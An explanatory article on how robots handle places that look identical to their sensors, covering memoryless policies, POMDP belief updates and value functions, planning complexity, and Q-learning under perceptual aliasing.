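# How Robots Choose Different Actions at Places That Look the Same to Their Sensors

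## When one sensor reading calls for two different actions

Robots choose their actions largely from their sensor readings, and most of the time each reading calls for one action. A problem arises when a robot returns to a place and gets the same readings as before, but the right action has changed. Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, built a small simulated robot with this problem. It drives at constant speed around a figure-eight track whose two loops share a central corridor. At the end of the corridor, it must turn left on odd visits and right on even ones. Its eight sensors measure the distance to the surrounding walls, which are the same on every visit.

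The researchers also trained two standard classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to predict the robot's next turn. Given the sensor readings, one classifier was right 57% of the time and the other 43%, about what guessing would give. Given the internal activity of the neural network that steered the robot, both were right every time. The robot alternated correctly even though the readings held no usable clue, so the alternation had to come from something inside the controller.

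### Observation, state, history and policy

An observation is everything the robot's sensors report at one moment, here eight distances. The hidden state is everything about the robot and its world that affects what happens next, and an observation may reveal only part of it. On the figure eight, the hidden state includes the robot's position, its heading, and the direction of its last turn, which determines whether a left turn is now correct.

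Under the usual definition of state, a past event can be part of the present state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, take the term from control theory, where a state holds all the information needed to predict the future, given the coming actions. Earlier states add nothing to the prediction, which is called the Markov property. On the figure eight, position and heading alone lack this property because two robots at the same spot, facing the same way, may need to turn in different directions. Adding the last turn to the description restores the property.

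A robot with access to its whole history, the sequence of all observations and actions so far, could look up its last turn at the crossing and do the opposite. The standard formal model of such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), condenses the history into a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states.

A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. It may be deterministic, always giving the same action for the same observation, or it may choose at random with fixed probabilities.

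### Why a memoryless policy fails at the crossing

A deterministic memoryless policy is a function π that maps each observation o to one action π(o). If o is the reading at the crossing and π(o) is "left", the robot turns left on every visit, so it circles one loop forever and is wrong on every even visit. If π(o) is "right", it is wrong on every odd visit.

Choosing at random does not solve the problem, because the robot uses the same probabilities on every visit. Suppose it turns left with probability p. It is then correct with probability p on odd visits and 1 − p on even visits, so on average it is right half the time, whatever p is. The chance of getting two successive visits right is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Even with the best choice of p, the robot would make ten correct turns in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

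This limit applies to any π that receives only o, whether π is a table with a few entries or a neural network with billions of parameters, and however it was produced. More training does not remove the limit.

Real sensor readings are never identical down to the last digit, so definitions for real robots refer to readings that are nearly the same. If a small difference between two readings reliably indicates the last turn, a policy can in principle use it, and the two states do not really look the same. The policy can't use a difference that is only noise. Osterberg, Wang and Schwager (2026), in *UniMem*, look for pairs of moments in recorded demonstrations where the observations almost match but the actions differ because of what happened earlier. Their simplest case is a robot arm that moves forward and then back along one path, so that at each point the same camera image and joint positions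 go with two opposite movements.

They tried something close to this in simulation, where an arm had to pick up a box and put it down once. The controller was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Without added memory, it succeeded in 52% of trials. A version that kept a record of past events succeeded in every trial, which shows that the model had the physical skill for the task but lacked knowledge of the phase. The 52% is not equivalent to the one half in the crossing argument, because lifting and lowering a box involves many small decisions, and an arm that wavers between the two may still complete the task.

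Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turned this kind of argument into theorems that also cover random choice. A controller that treats two histories alike makes each choice with the same probability after both. If the histories require opposite choices, it must have some chance of choosing wrongly after at least one of them. Nayebi measures this loss as a shortfall from the best achievable success rate. A controller with a small average shortfall must therefore retain whatever information distinguishes the two histories. Theorems of this kind cannot show that a controller must distinguish histories that never require different choices.

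### Harmless and harmful aliasing

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more hidden states give the same observation. The term goes back to Whitehead and Ballard (1991), who called aliasing potentially "a blessing or a curse" in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*.

The figure eight has both harmless and harmful ambiguity. Throughout the central corridor, the sensor readings don't show which way the robot last turned. For most of the corridor this doesn't matter, because the robot should drive straight in either case, and a policy that treats the two cases alike is simpler and performs just as well. At the crossing the ambiguity is harmful because the two cases require different actions.

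The harm depends on the task as well as the sensors. If the robot's task were to turn left every time, the crossing would be as harmless as the corridor, even though its walls and the eight distances would be unchanged. So you can't tell from a robot's sensors alone whether it needs a memory. Some later authors, including Osterberg and colleagues, reserve the word "aliasing" for the harmful kind. Even the harmless kind can disrupt certain learning algorithms, but it doesn't limit what a finished memoryless policy can do.

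### What better sensors could reveal and what they could not

Some states are hidden because the robot's sensors are poor. Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and has to decide whether to back up. The right decision depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which a second, rear-facing camera would show.

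Other hidden states leave no visible trace. In *ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a robot pulls tissues from a box, and no image shows how many it has already pulled, so the count is "never observed, only inferred". In *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (Chung, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm must lift a bowl and put it back on its plate three, five or seven times. The bowl ends each round in the same place, so even a higher-resolution camera could not show how many rounds the arm has completed.

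A task that seems to belong to one of these two kinds may belong to the other. In *ReCAT*, Vanjani, Hatab and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the task of putting exactly two scoops of soil into a pot, laying down the shovel and planting a flower. The view of the shovel over the pot looks alike after one scoop and after two, but the arm should scoop again after the first and stop after the second. The second scoop does leave a trace, because it makes the pot heavier, so a scale under the pot might tell the two moments apart when the cameras cannot. A scale under the tissue box might also work if someone had recorded the starting weight.

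*KeyMemVLA* (2026) removes visible signs of progress from one of its counting tasks. A robot has to drop a set number of orange blocks, between one and three, into each of two bins. Each block disappears once it is in a bin, and fresh blocks replace the used ones on the table, so neither the bins nor the supply shows how many the robot has dropped. The target numbers appear only in the first image, so the robot has to remember those too.

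Elapsed time raises the same difficulty. In another of Vanjani and colleagues' tasks, the arm places a pot on a stove, waits about 30 seconds and then puts a pepper in. A wait counted as correct if it lasted between 29 and 31 seconds, and the scene hardly changed during it. Sensors that measure the present state of the world can reveal a past event only if the event left a trace. A clock in view of the camera would not be enough, because the robot would also need to have stored the starting time. A stopwatch that starts when the pot touches the stove would be enough, but it is itself a form of memory, as is a counter mounted at the crossing of the figure eight.

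### Four remedies, and modules as a possible fifth

Designers have four basic ways to deal with harmful aliasing.

- They can let the robot sense more, either by adding a sensor or by having the robot turn and look around.
- They can randomise, so that the robot does not repeat the same mistake forever.
- They can give the controller internal memory, meaning any quantity inside it that carries over from one moment to the next and affects actions.
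- They can have the robot mark the world and later sense the mark, which is external memory.

Which of these works depends on why the state is hidden and how serious a mistake would be. Sensing more solves the battery charger problem, but it doesn't help at the crossing unless someone adds a signal there. In a second experiment, Chaix-Eichel and colleagues gave the network two extra inputs, one for left and one for right, and switched on the appropriate one while the robot was in the central corridor. The robot could then follow other sequences, such as two loops on one side followed by two on the other. Without the signals, the original network could produce only the alternation it had learned. But the experimenters had to supply the signals, which meant they were keeping track of the sequence for the robot.

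Randomising suits tasks in which a wrong step only wastes time. In an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot going from an office to a printer often ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but need opposite moves. Under any fixed rule it gets stuck in some cases, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. If it goes east with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4, it always arrives eventually. At the crossing, however, every wrong turn is a failure, and an arm cannot easily remove a third scoop of soil once it has tipped it into the pot.

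Internal memory handles both cases, and very little can be enough. On the figure eight, the controller needs only one bit, which it flips at each pass and uses to choose its turn. The experiment used a recurrent network, which feeds some of its own past activity back in as input, and no bit was set aside for the purpose. The direction of the next turn appeared in that activity a few dozen time steps after the previous turn. A full loop took about 350 steps, so the network had to hold the information for most of the loop. Counting can take more memory, since a controller that must lift a bowl seven times and then stop has to distinguish eight stages, from no lifts to seven, which requires three bits.

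A robot can keep the record outside its controller by marking the world. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compare this to tying a string around a finger or leaving a book by the door. The mark changes what the sensors report later, so a memoryless policy can then choose the right action. A robot driving a figure eight could use a block at the crossing, turning towards the side where the block lies and pushing it to the other side as it passes. The argument about functions still holds, but the robot has made the inputs differ between the two visits. The method needs something that the robot can change and that stays put until the robot returns.

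Modules are often suggested as a fifth remedy. A module is a part of the controller that can produce actions by itself, for instance one for left turns and one for right turns, and a selector chooses which one controls the robot. Whether this helps depends on what the selector uses to choose. If it uses only the current observation, it will pick the same module, or pick with the same odds, at every visit to the crossing, and the robot is no better off. A selector that uses a stored bit can alternate between modules. So can one that steps through the modules in a fixed order, because its place in that order carries over between visits and is therefore an internal memory.

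## The standard formal model, worked through on two states that look the same

On the figure eight, the controller only has to remember the last turn. In most tasks it is harder to tell what to remember. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes slip, and its sensors sometimes report a corner where there is a corridor. Even with a map, the robot has to work out its location from many unreliable readings and act while still unsure. The POMDP is a general way to set up such a problem. From it, a designer can derive what the robot should keep from its history and how much each action is then worth.

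The model predates its use in robotics. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit version and Striebel with a proof that the belief can replace the whole history. Around the same time, Aoki and Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, formulated the problem for control theory. An earlier writer had compared the ordinary Markov decision process to a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan adds fog, so the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on.

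### The parts of the model

In 1994 Singh and colleagues used a small POMDP to show how badly a robot can perform when two states look the same. The robot is always in state 1a or 1b and gets the same observation in both. Action A takes it to 1a and action B takes it to 1b, wherever it was before. In 1b, A is the right action and gives a reward of R, while B gives −R. In 1a the rewards are reversed. The right action therefore always moves the robot to the other state, and the wrong one leaves it where it is. After either action, the robot should take the other one next, as at the crossing of the figure eight.

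A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states, here 1a and 1b;
- a set of actions, here A and B;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, here always 0 or 1;
- rewards r(s, a), the average payment for taking action a in state s, here R or −R;
- a set of observations, here with a single member;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′, here always 1;
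- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards by themselves make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the controller always sees the state. Observation probabilities add uncertainty about the state. They cover both perceptual aliasing and noise, which makes one state give different readings at different times.

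The robot aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, so a robot that earns 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum also equals the expected undiscounted total if every step has a 10% chance of being the last, since such a run lasts ten steps on average.

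Planning with a POMDP assumes that all of these probabilities and rewards are known and that only the current state is uncertain. It also assumes that the reward is the designer's score, which the controller receives only if the designer includes it among the observations.

### How the belief changes with each step

The belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). Suppose the robot takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief in a state s′ is the probability of s′ given the old belief, the action and the observation, and Bayes' rule breaks this up as follows:

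b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The reading depends only on the action and on the state it led to, so the first factor is O(s′, a, o). The robot can have reached s′ from any earlier state, so the second factor is a sum over all of them. This gives the belief update:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A program first predicts the probability that the action took the robot to each state, then multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the actual reading in that state, and finally rescales the results.

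Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. Square 3 is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there, while squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same. When the robot tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the row, it stays put. At the start, it is equally likely to be on any of the three squares that look the same.

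After one move east, the predicted probabilities are 0.067 for square 1, 0.3 for square 2, 0.333 for square 3 (the goal) and 0.3 for square 4. If the robot does not see the goal, the probability of square 3 becomes zero. The other three add up to 0.667, so they are rescaled to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now probably in square 4, although both readings fitted squares 1 and 2 just as well, because the calculation combines the readings with what the moves would have done from each square.

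### Why the belief can replace the history

If two different histories lead to the same belief, they give each present state the same probability. By the Markov property, what happens next depends on the past only through the present state, so any action has the same expected reward after both histories, and each possible reading has the same chance of following it. The update uses only the old belief, the action and the reading, so the same action and reading will produce matching beliefs at every later step too. A controller that stored the complete history therefore could not earn more reward than one that stored only the belief. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

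A single best guess at the state leaves out how uncertain the robot is. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only the likelier floor, it would have no record of its uncertainty, and so no reason to stop and look for a sign on the wall.

The belief can also hold more information than the robot needs. Two beliefs that lead to the same actions from now on, whatever the sensor readings, can share one memory state. The proof shows only that no information beyond the belief is useful, and it assumes the model is correct. If the real wheels slip more often than T specifies, the computed belief is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

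### What each kind of policy earns on the two states

In the two-state example, the differences between policies are large. Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the robot start in either state with equal probability.

A robot that could tell the states apart would take the right action every time and collect 10.

A deterministic memoryless policy can only be "always A" or "always B", because there is only one observation. With "always A", a robot that starts in 1b earns 1, moves to 1a and loses 1 at every step after that, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in 1a, it loses 1 at every step, for a total of −10. The average is −9, and "always B" gives the same figures with the states swapped. Even from the better start, the robot earns 18 less than it would if it could distinguish the two states. This gap grows in proportion to R, so it has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues used this to argue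 that learning algorithms designed for visible states do not degrade gracefully when some of the state is hidden.

If the robot tosses a fair coin at each step, its expected reward is always zero, so its value is 0. No other fixed probability does better when the robot is equally likely to start in either state, because choosing A with probability p gives a value of −9(2p − 1)², which is zero at p = ½ and negative everywhere else. A robot that always starts in 1b could do slightly better by favouring A, but its value would be at most about 0.03.

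Alternating between A and B does far better. If the first action is right, so is every later one, and the robot collects 10. If the first action is wrong, the robot stays where it is, and the opposite action, which it takes next, is right. It loses 1 once and then earns 1 at every later step, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8. The average is 9.

| Policy | Better start | Worse start | Even chance of either |
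|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates | 10 | 8 | 9 |

A controller that can't see the starting state can earn at most 9 on average here. Its first action is as likely to be wrong as right, so that step earns 0 on average, and each later step earns at most 1.

The belief update explains why so little memory is enough. Whatever the robot believed before, it is certain to be in 1a after action A and in 1b after action B. The observation is always the same, so it adds no information, and the last action alone determines the belief. A controller that stores that action, which takes one bit, can therefore do as well as one that stores the full history. Singh and colleagues were looking for the best that a robot could do with no memory, so they excluded alternation, which they said requires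 a memory of elapsed time. On this problem, adding the one bit raises the expected return by 9.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

In a problem this small, one can find the best policy by inspection. For larger problems, the standard method treats the belief itself as the state. The controller can always compute its own belief, so this new state is never hidden, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. But the new process has infinitely many states, since even with only two hidden states, the probability assigned to one of them can be any number from 0 to 1.

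Let V(b) be the most that any policy can be expected to collect from belief b onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₐₒ) ]

Here bₐₒ is the belief that the update produces after action a and observation o. The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages the value of the robot's next belief over the readings it might get. The best action is the one with the largest total. If the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities and the first sum is the true average reward, even though, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, the robot appears to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state.

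For the example, write b for the probability of being in 1a. Action A then pays 1 − 2b on average and leads to certainty about 1a, while B pays 2b − 1 and leads to certainty about 1b. A robot that is certain of its state can earn 1 at every step by alternating, so V is 10 at both ends of the range. The equation becomes

V(b) = max [ 1 − 2b + 0.9 × 10, 2b − 1 + 0.9 × 10 ] = 9 + |2b − 1|

The graph is a V that falls from 10 at each end to 9 at b = ½. This minimum matches the average for alternation in the table.

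### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

The arms of that V are straight because, with a finite number of steps to go, the best achievable value is always a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* and illustrated it with the maintenance of a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot see directly.

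The proof is easiest to follow with what Kaelbling and colleagues call policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan for t steps. It specifies a first action, then a next action for each reading that might follow, and so on to the last step. For each known starting state s, a tree has a fixed expected value. If the robot has only a belief b, the tree's value is the average of those fixed values, weighted by b(s). This average is linear in the weights, so the graph of each tree's value is a straight line over two states, a plane over three, and a hyperplane over more.

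Finitely many actions, observations and steps give finitely many trees. The robot should follow the best tree at each belief, so the optimal value is the upper edge of a finite set of lines or planes. This edge is made of flat pieces and is convex, meaning it can only bend upwards.

With one observation there is nothing to branch on, and a policy tree for the two-state example is just a sequence of actions. For two steps there are four:

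| Sequence | Value from 1a | Value from 1b |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| A, B | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| B, A | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| B, B | 0.1 | −1.9 |

From both states, "A, B" is better than "A, A" and "B, A" is better than "B, B", so a planner can discard "A, A" and "B, B" whatever the belief. The lines for the two remaining plans cross at b = ½, where both have a value of 0.9, and their upper edge is a V of the same shape as before. Adding more steps raises the V without changing its shape, and its lowest point approaches 9.

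Convexity also means that information can't hurt a robot that plans correctly. If the robot is told its state before it acts, its expected value is the weighted average of the values at the two ends of the graph. Because the graph bends upwards, that average is never below the value at the robot's present belief. In the example, learning the starting state is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to a robot that has no idea where it is, and nothing to one that is already certain. A sensor is not worth using if using it reduces the reward by more than the information adds.

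Over an infinite horizon, the value function stays convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces, though the two-state example still needs only two. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, Sondik (1978) identified a class of policies whose value functions remain piecewise linear, which an algorithm can represent exactly.

### When the actions are unreliable

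So far, memory has made up for nearly all of what the robot could not see, but this depended on its actions being perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that each action leads to its usual state only 90% of the time and to the other state 10% of the time. The reward still depends on the state in which the robot acted and the action it chose.

The last action alone still determines the belief, which is now 0.9 for 1a and 0.1 for 1b after A, and the reverse after B. Alternating is still the best policy, but after the first step the robot chooses the right action only nine times in ten. It then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step on average, so the value from an even start is 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 7.2. (If the rewards depended on whether the robot actually moved, the value would be 5.76.) A robot that could see its state would still earn 10. The unknown start accounts for 1 of the 2.8 difference, and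 the slips account for 1.8.

More memory would not recover this loss. Slips don't show up in the sensor readings, so a complete record of the past helps no more than the single bit. Recording the rewards would not help either, because they depend on where the robot was before it acted, and a slip is equally likely from both states. Only a better sensor or a more reliable motor could recover the loss. Slips do improve the worst policy, "always A", from −9 to −7.2, because they occasionally move the robot into the state where A is right.

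Unequal slips have a different effect. Singh and colleagues mention a version in which only the wrong action can slip, with a small chance of landing the robot in the other state. If that chance is 10% and the robot alternates from an even start, the probability that it is in the state where its last action should have put it is 0.95, then 0.995, then 0.9995, and so on. The belief takes a new value at every step, so tracking it exactly would take unlimited precision. Doing so would not change any of the robot's actions, because the right choice is still to alternate, which needs one bit of memory and has a value of about 8.9.

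### Acting in order to find out

In the two-state example, no action helps the robot learn which state it is in. Most POMDPs include actions that do, and the model handles them without any additions because the Bellman equation already accounts for how every action changes both the world and the robot's belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain this with a problem that has become a standard test case. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. The agent can also listen, which loses it 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either.

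Opening a door at random is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so with a single step left an unsure agent should listen, even though it will have no chance to use what it hears. It should open a door only if its belief in one side exceeds 0.9. One report raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, which is not enough, and a second report for the same side raises it to 0.97. Over an infinite horizon, the best plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more reports for one side than for the other. A controller can follow this plan by keeping a small running count of the difference, without computing probabilities.

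The amount of memory needed depends on the quality of the sensor. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best plan required a lead of five reports. Both versions had the same number of states, actions and observations, and no known formula gives the necessary memory from the size of a problem. They also note that in some problems with only two states, the best policy has to count without limit, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

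### The cost of exact planning

Exact planning is difficult because the number of policy trees grows rapidly with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, a tree starts with one of three actions, followed by a shorter tree for each of two possible readings. There are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Pruning helps a great deal, since only five of the 27 two-step trees are best for at least one belief, but the number of useful trees can also grow quickly. Kaelbling and colleagues devised an algorithm that avoids building most of the useless trees, but still found it impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

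Better programming won't remove the difficulty in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning over a finite horizon with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Planning is much easier when the state is visible. It takes on the order of K⁴ operations if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). The same paper notes that the hardness result holds even if a given state always produces the same reading, so states that look alike are enough to make planning hard, even without sensor noise. Even finding the best memoryless policy is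 NP-hard, as Peshkin and colleagues report from earlier work by Littman.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP and target value whether some policy reaches the target. The proof builds on an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random with each one. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string will bring it to an accepting state with more than a given probability. Such a machine is much like a robot whose sensors always report the same thing, with the string as its sequence of actions. The theorem rules out a method that works for every POMDP, but many individual cases can still be solved, and the two-state example is an easy one.

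The theorem also does not rule out approximating the value of a discounted problem. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards after step 66 change the total by less than 0.01. Given enough computing time, a planner can ignore them, solve the remaining finite problem, and compute the value to within 0.01. It cannot always determine whether a value very close to a given threshold is above or below it. Without discounting, even approximating the value is undecidable in general, though it is possible for some restricted classes of problems. For one such class, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best probability of reaching a goal to any desired precision. The algorithm's running time is triply exponential, which is far too long for a robot.

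Practical planners therefore look for good policies rather than optimal ones. An early idea was to compute values only at points on a grid over the space of beliefs. With two states and steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points. With 89 states, the size of an office-hallway problem that Kaelbling and colleagues mention, the same spacing gives about 14 trillion. But a robot that starts in a known part of the building and moves sensibly will hold only a tiny fraction of those beliefs. Two widely used methods, point-based value iteration and SARSOP, therefore use only a representative set of beliefs that the robot can reach, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains. Point-based value iteration finds such beliefs by simulating the robot and keeps a single plane for each, so the number of planes does not multiply with each extra step.

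A method called POMCP plans while the robot is running. At each decision, it draws possible current states from the belief, simulates many sequences of actions and readings from them, and picks the action with the best average result. After the next real reading, it repeats the search from the new belief. It never computes a policy for beliefs that do not arise, and its choices improve with more planning time.

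All three methods still need the transition and observation probabilities, or at least a simulator that samples from them. Engineers can often supply these for a robot on a mapped office floor. For a camera-guided arm that handles soil or tissues, they would need the probability of every possible image.

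## Learning to act from the current reading alone

A robot that learns by trial and error does not need known probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to reward. When the state is hidden, the simplest approach is to treat each reading as if it were the state. In 1991, Whitehead and Ballard examined how this goes wrong.

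### A robot that had to choose where to look

Their simulated robot faced piles of four blocks on a conveyor belt. One block in each pile was green, and the robot earned a reward of 5,000 for picking it up, often after clearing other blocks off the top. If it had not succeeded after 30 actions, the pile fell off the belt and a new one arrived.

A complete description of a pile grows very quickly with the number of blocks, so Whitehead and Ballard gave the robot active vision. It had two markers that it could point at blocks, one for the place where its hand would act and one only for looking. Its reading was 20 bits, mostly about the two marked blocks, such as their colour and how many blocks lay on top of them. If neither marker was on the green block, the robot could get the same 20 bits whether it had one block to clear or three. This aliasing came from where the robot was looking, so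 looking elsewhere could remove it.

Crook and Hayes (2003) report in *Learning in a State of Confusion* that Q-learning, a standard learning method, did only slightly better on this task than choosing at random.

### How one-step learning spreads an error

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(x, a) for each reading x and action a. The number estimates the discounted reward that the robot will collect if it takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. When action a brings reward r and a new reading x′, the program makes this correction:

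Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. A related method, TD(0), evaluates a fixed policy in the same way, storing one value V(x) per reading. Q-learning and TD(0) are both one-step methods because they use one observed reward and take the stored value of the next reading as the estimate of all later reward. If each reading identifies the state, Q-learning converges to the correct values as long as the robot keeps trying every action and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

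Whitehead and Ballard used a corridor of eight positions to show the problem with aliasing. The robot can move left or right, and it earns a reward of 5,000 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. Positions 2 and 5 give the same sensor reading. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, position 2 is worth 2,048 and position 5 is worth 4,000, but the program can store only one value for both.

Suppose the robot always starts at the left end and drives right, so that it passes both positions equally often. The one-step values then settle as follows:

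| Position | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,311 | 1,720 |
| 1 | 1,638 | 2,151 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2,151 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The error has spread to positions that the robot can identify. Position 4's value is too low because it comes from the shared reading to its right. At position 3, moving left now looks better than moving right (2,688 against 2,151). If the robot follows these values, it turns back towards position 2 and rarely reaches position 5. The shared value then falls, moving right looks better again, and the cycle starts over.

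This aliasing can stop a robot from learning a policy that solves the corridor perfectly, even though the right action is the same at both aliased positions.

### Looking again before acting

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to have the robot look around between actions. After each action on the blocks, it moved its looking marker four times, collecting up to five readings of the same scene. It then considered each pairing of a reading with an action, and normally took the action in the pair with the highest value, which they called the "lion". If the next step suggested that the lion's value was too high, the program reset that value to zero.

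This rule works because the value of an aliased reading is an average over the states that produce it, so it is too high for some of them. The robot eventually meets one of those states, and the program resets the value. A reading that identifies everything relevant can keep an accurate value once the robot has learned the rest of the way to the goal. In the block task, the readings that kept their values were those with the looking marker on the green block.

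Over 200 runs of 1,000 piles each, the robot learned the easy piles first and eventually needed just under 12 steps per pile, about 25% more than the optimum. It still failed on roughly a tenth of the piles with three blocks on top of the green one. Some of the extra steps came from random actions, which it kept taking one time in ten.

The method requires actions to always have the same effect, because a single action that goes wrong by chance can make the program erase a correct value. It also assumes that the robot can find an unambiguous reading for every state by looking around. Whitehead and Ballard gave the counterexample of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop.

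### What the learned values converge to

In the corridor, the values and the policy kept changing each other. Singh and colleagues separated the two by fixing the policy that the robot follows while it learns. They proved that TD(0) then converges, with probability one, to the solution of

V(X) = Σₛ P(s | X) [ R(s) + γ Σ_X′ P(s, X′) V(X′) ]

Here P(s | X) is the long-run fraction of X readings that occur in state s, R(s) is the average reward in s, and P(s, X′) is the chance that the next reading after s is X′. Each learned value is therefore an average over the states that produce the reading, weighted by how often the robot is in each when it gets that reading. Q-learning converges to a similar average for each reading and action if the fixed policy keeps trying every action and can lead from any state to any other.

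The weights depend on the policy. When each reading comes from only one state, the way the robot explores doesn't affect the final values. With aliasing, a robot that explores more around position 5 of the corridor learns a higher value for the shared reading than one that explores more around position 2. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) adds that the proof does not identify any ordinary Markov decision process for which the final values would be correct.

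Singh and colleagues also showed that the limit can hide an important difference. In their example, two readings both lead to the same third reading, with no reward on the way. After one of them the robot always goes on to collect a reward of 2, but after the other it does not. TD(0) gives both the same value because it uses only the immediate reward and the stored value of the third reading, which are the same in both cases.

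The same error can occur even when the best policy needs no memory. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example in which a treasure lies behind the left door and a tiger behind the right. For a policy that always enters, one-step learning gives the readings "left" and "right" equal values. The paper calls the distance between learned and true values "aliasing bias".

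### The best memoryless policy is hard to find

Instead of learning values, one could search directly for the best deterministic memoryless policy, but Littman showed in 1994 that this search is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) describes the yes-or-no version, whether any such policy meets a given performance target, as NP-complete. Checking one policy is easy because it only requires solving a set of linear equations. But with four actions and 30 readings there are about 10¹⁸ policies, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

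Allowing random choice does not make the search easier. Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best fixed odds is NP-hard even if every state gives the same reading. Their proof turns a network of points into a POMDP with one state and one action for each point. Each action takes the robot to that action's point from anywhere. The robot is penalised if its next action is the same or belongs to a neighbouring point. Because it has no memory of its last action, it does best to choose at random, with equal odds, among the actions for the largest set of points in which no two are neighbours. Finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem. A deterministic policy for the same robot is a single action, so a program can find the best one by trying each in turn.

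### Passing rewards further back

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical tasks may be easier. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, pointed out that the negative results on learning applied only to one-step methods. They tested Sarsa with eligibility traces. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Each time the robot takes an action, that action and the current reading receive a trace, which is multiplied by γλ at each later step. Every correction changes the stored values in proportion to their traces, so a reward can affect a choice made many steps earlier without passing through the stored value of an aliased reading.

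Loch and Singh set λ to 0.9 and ran the method on four simulated tasks:

- In Sutton's grid world, a robot senses the eight squares around it and has to reach a goal past obstacles.
- In an office with 89 states, the robot gets the correct reading only 70% of the time.
- In Parr and Russell's small grid, it senses only walls to its left and right and must avoid a penalty square next to the goal.
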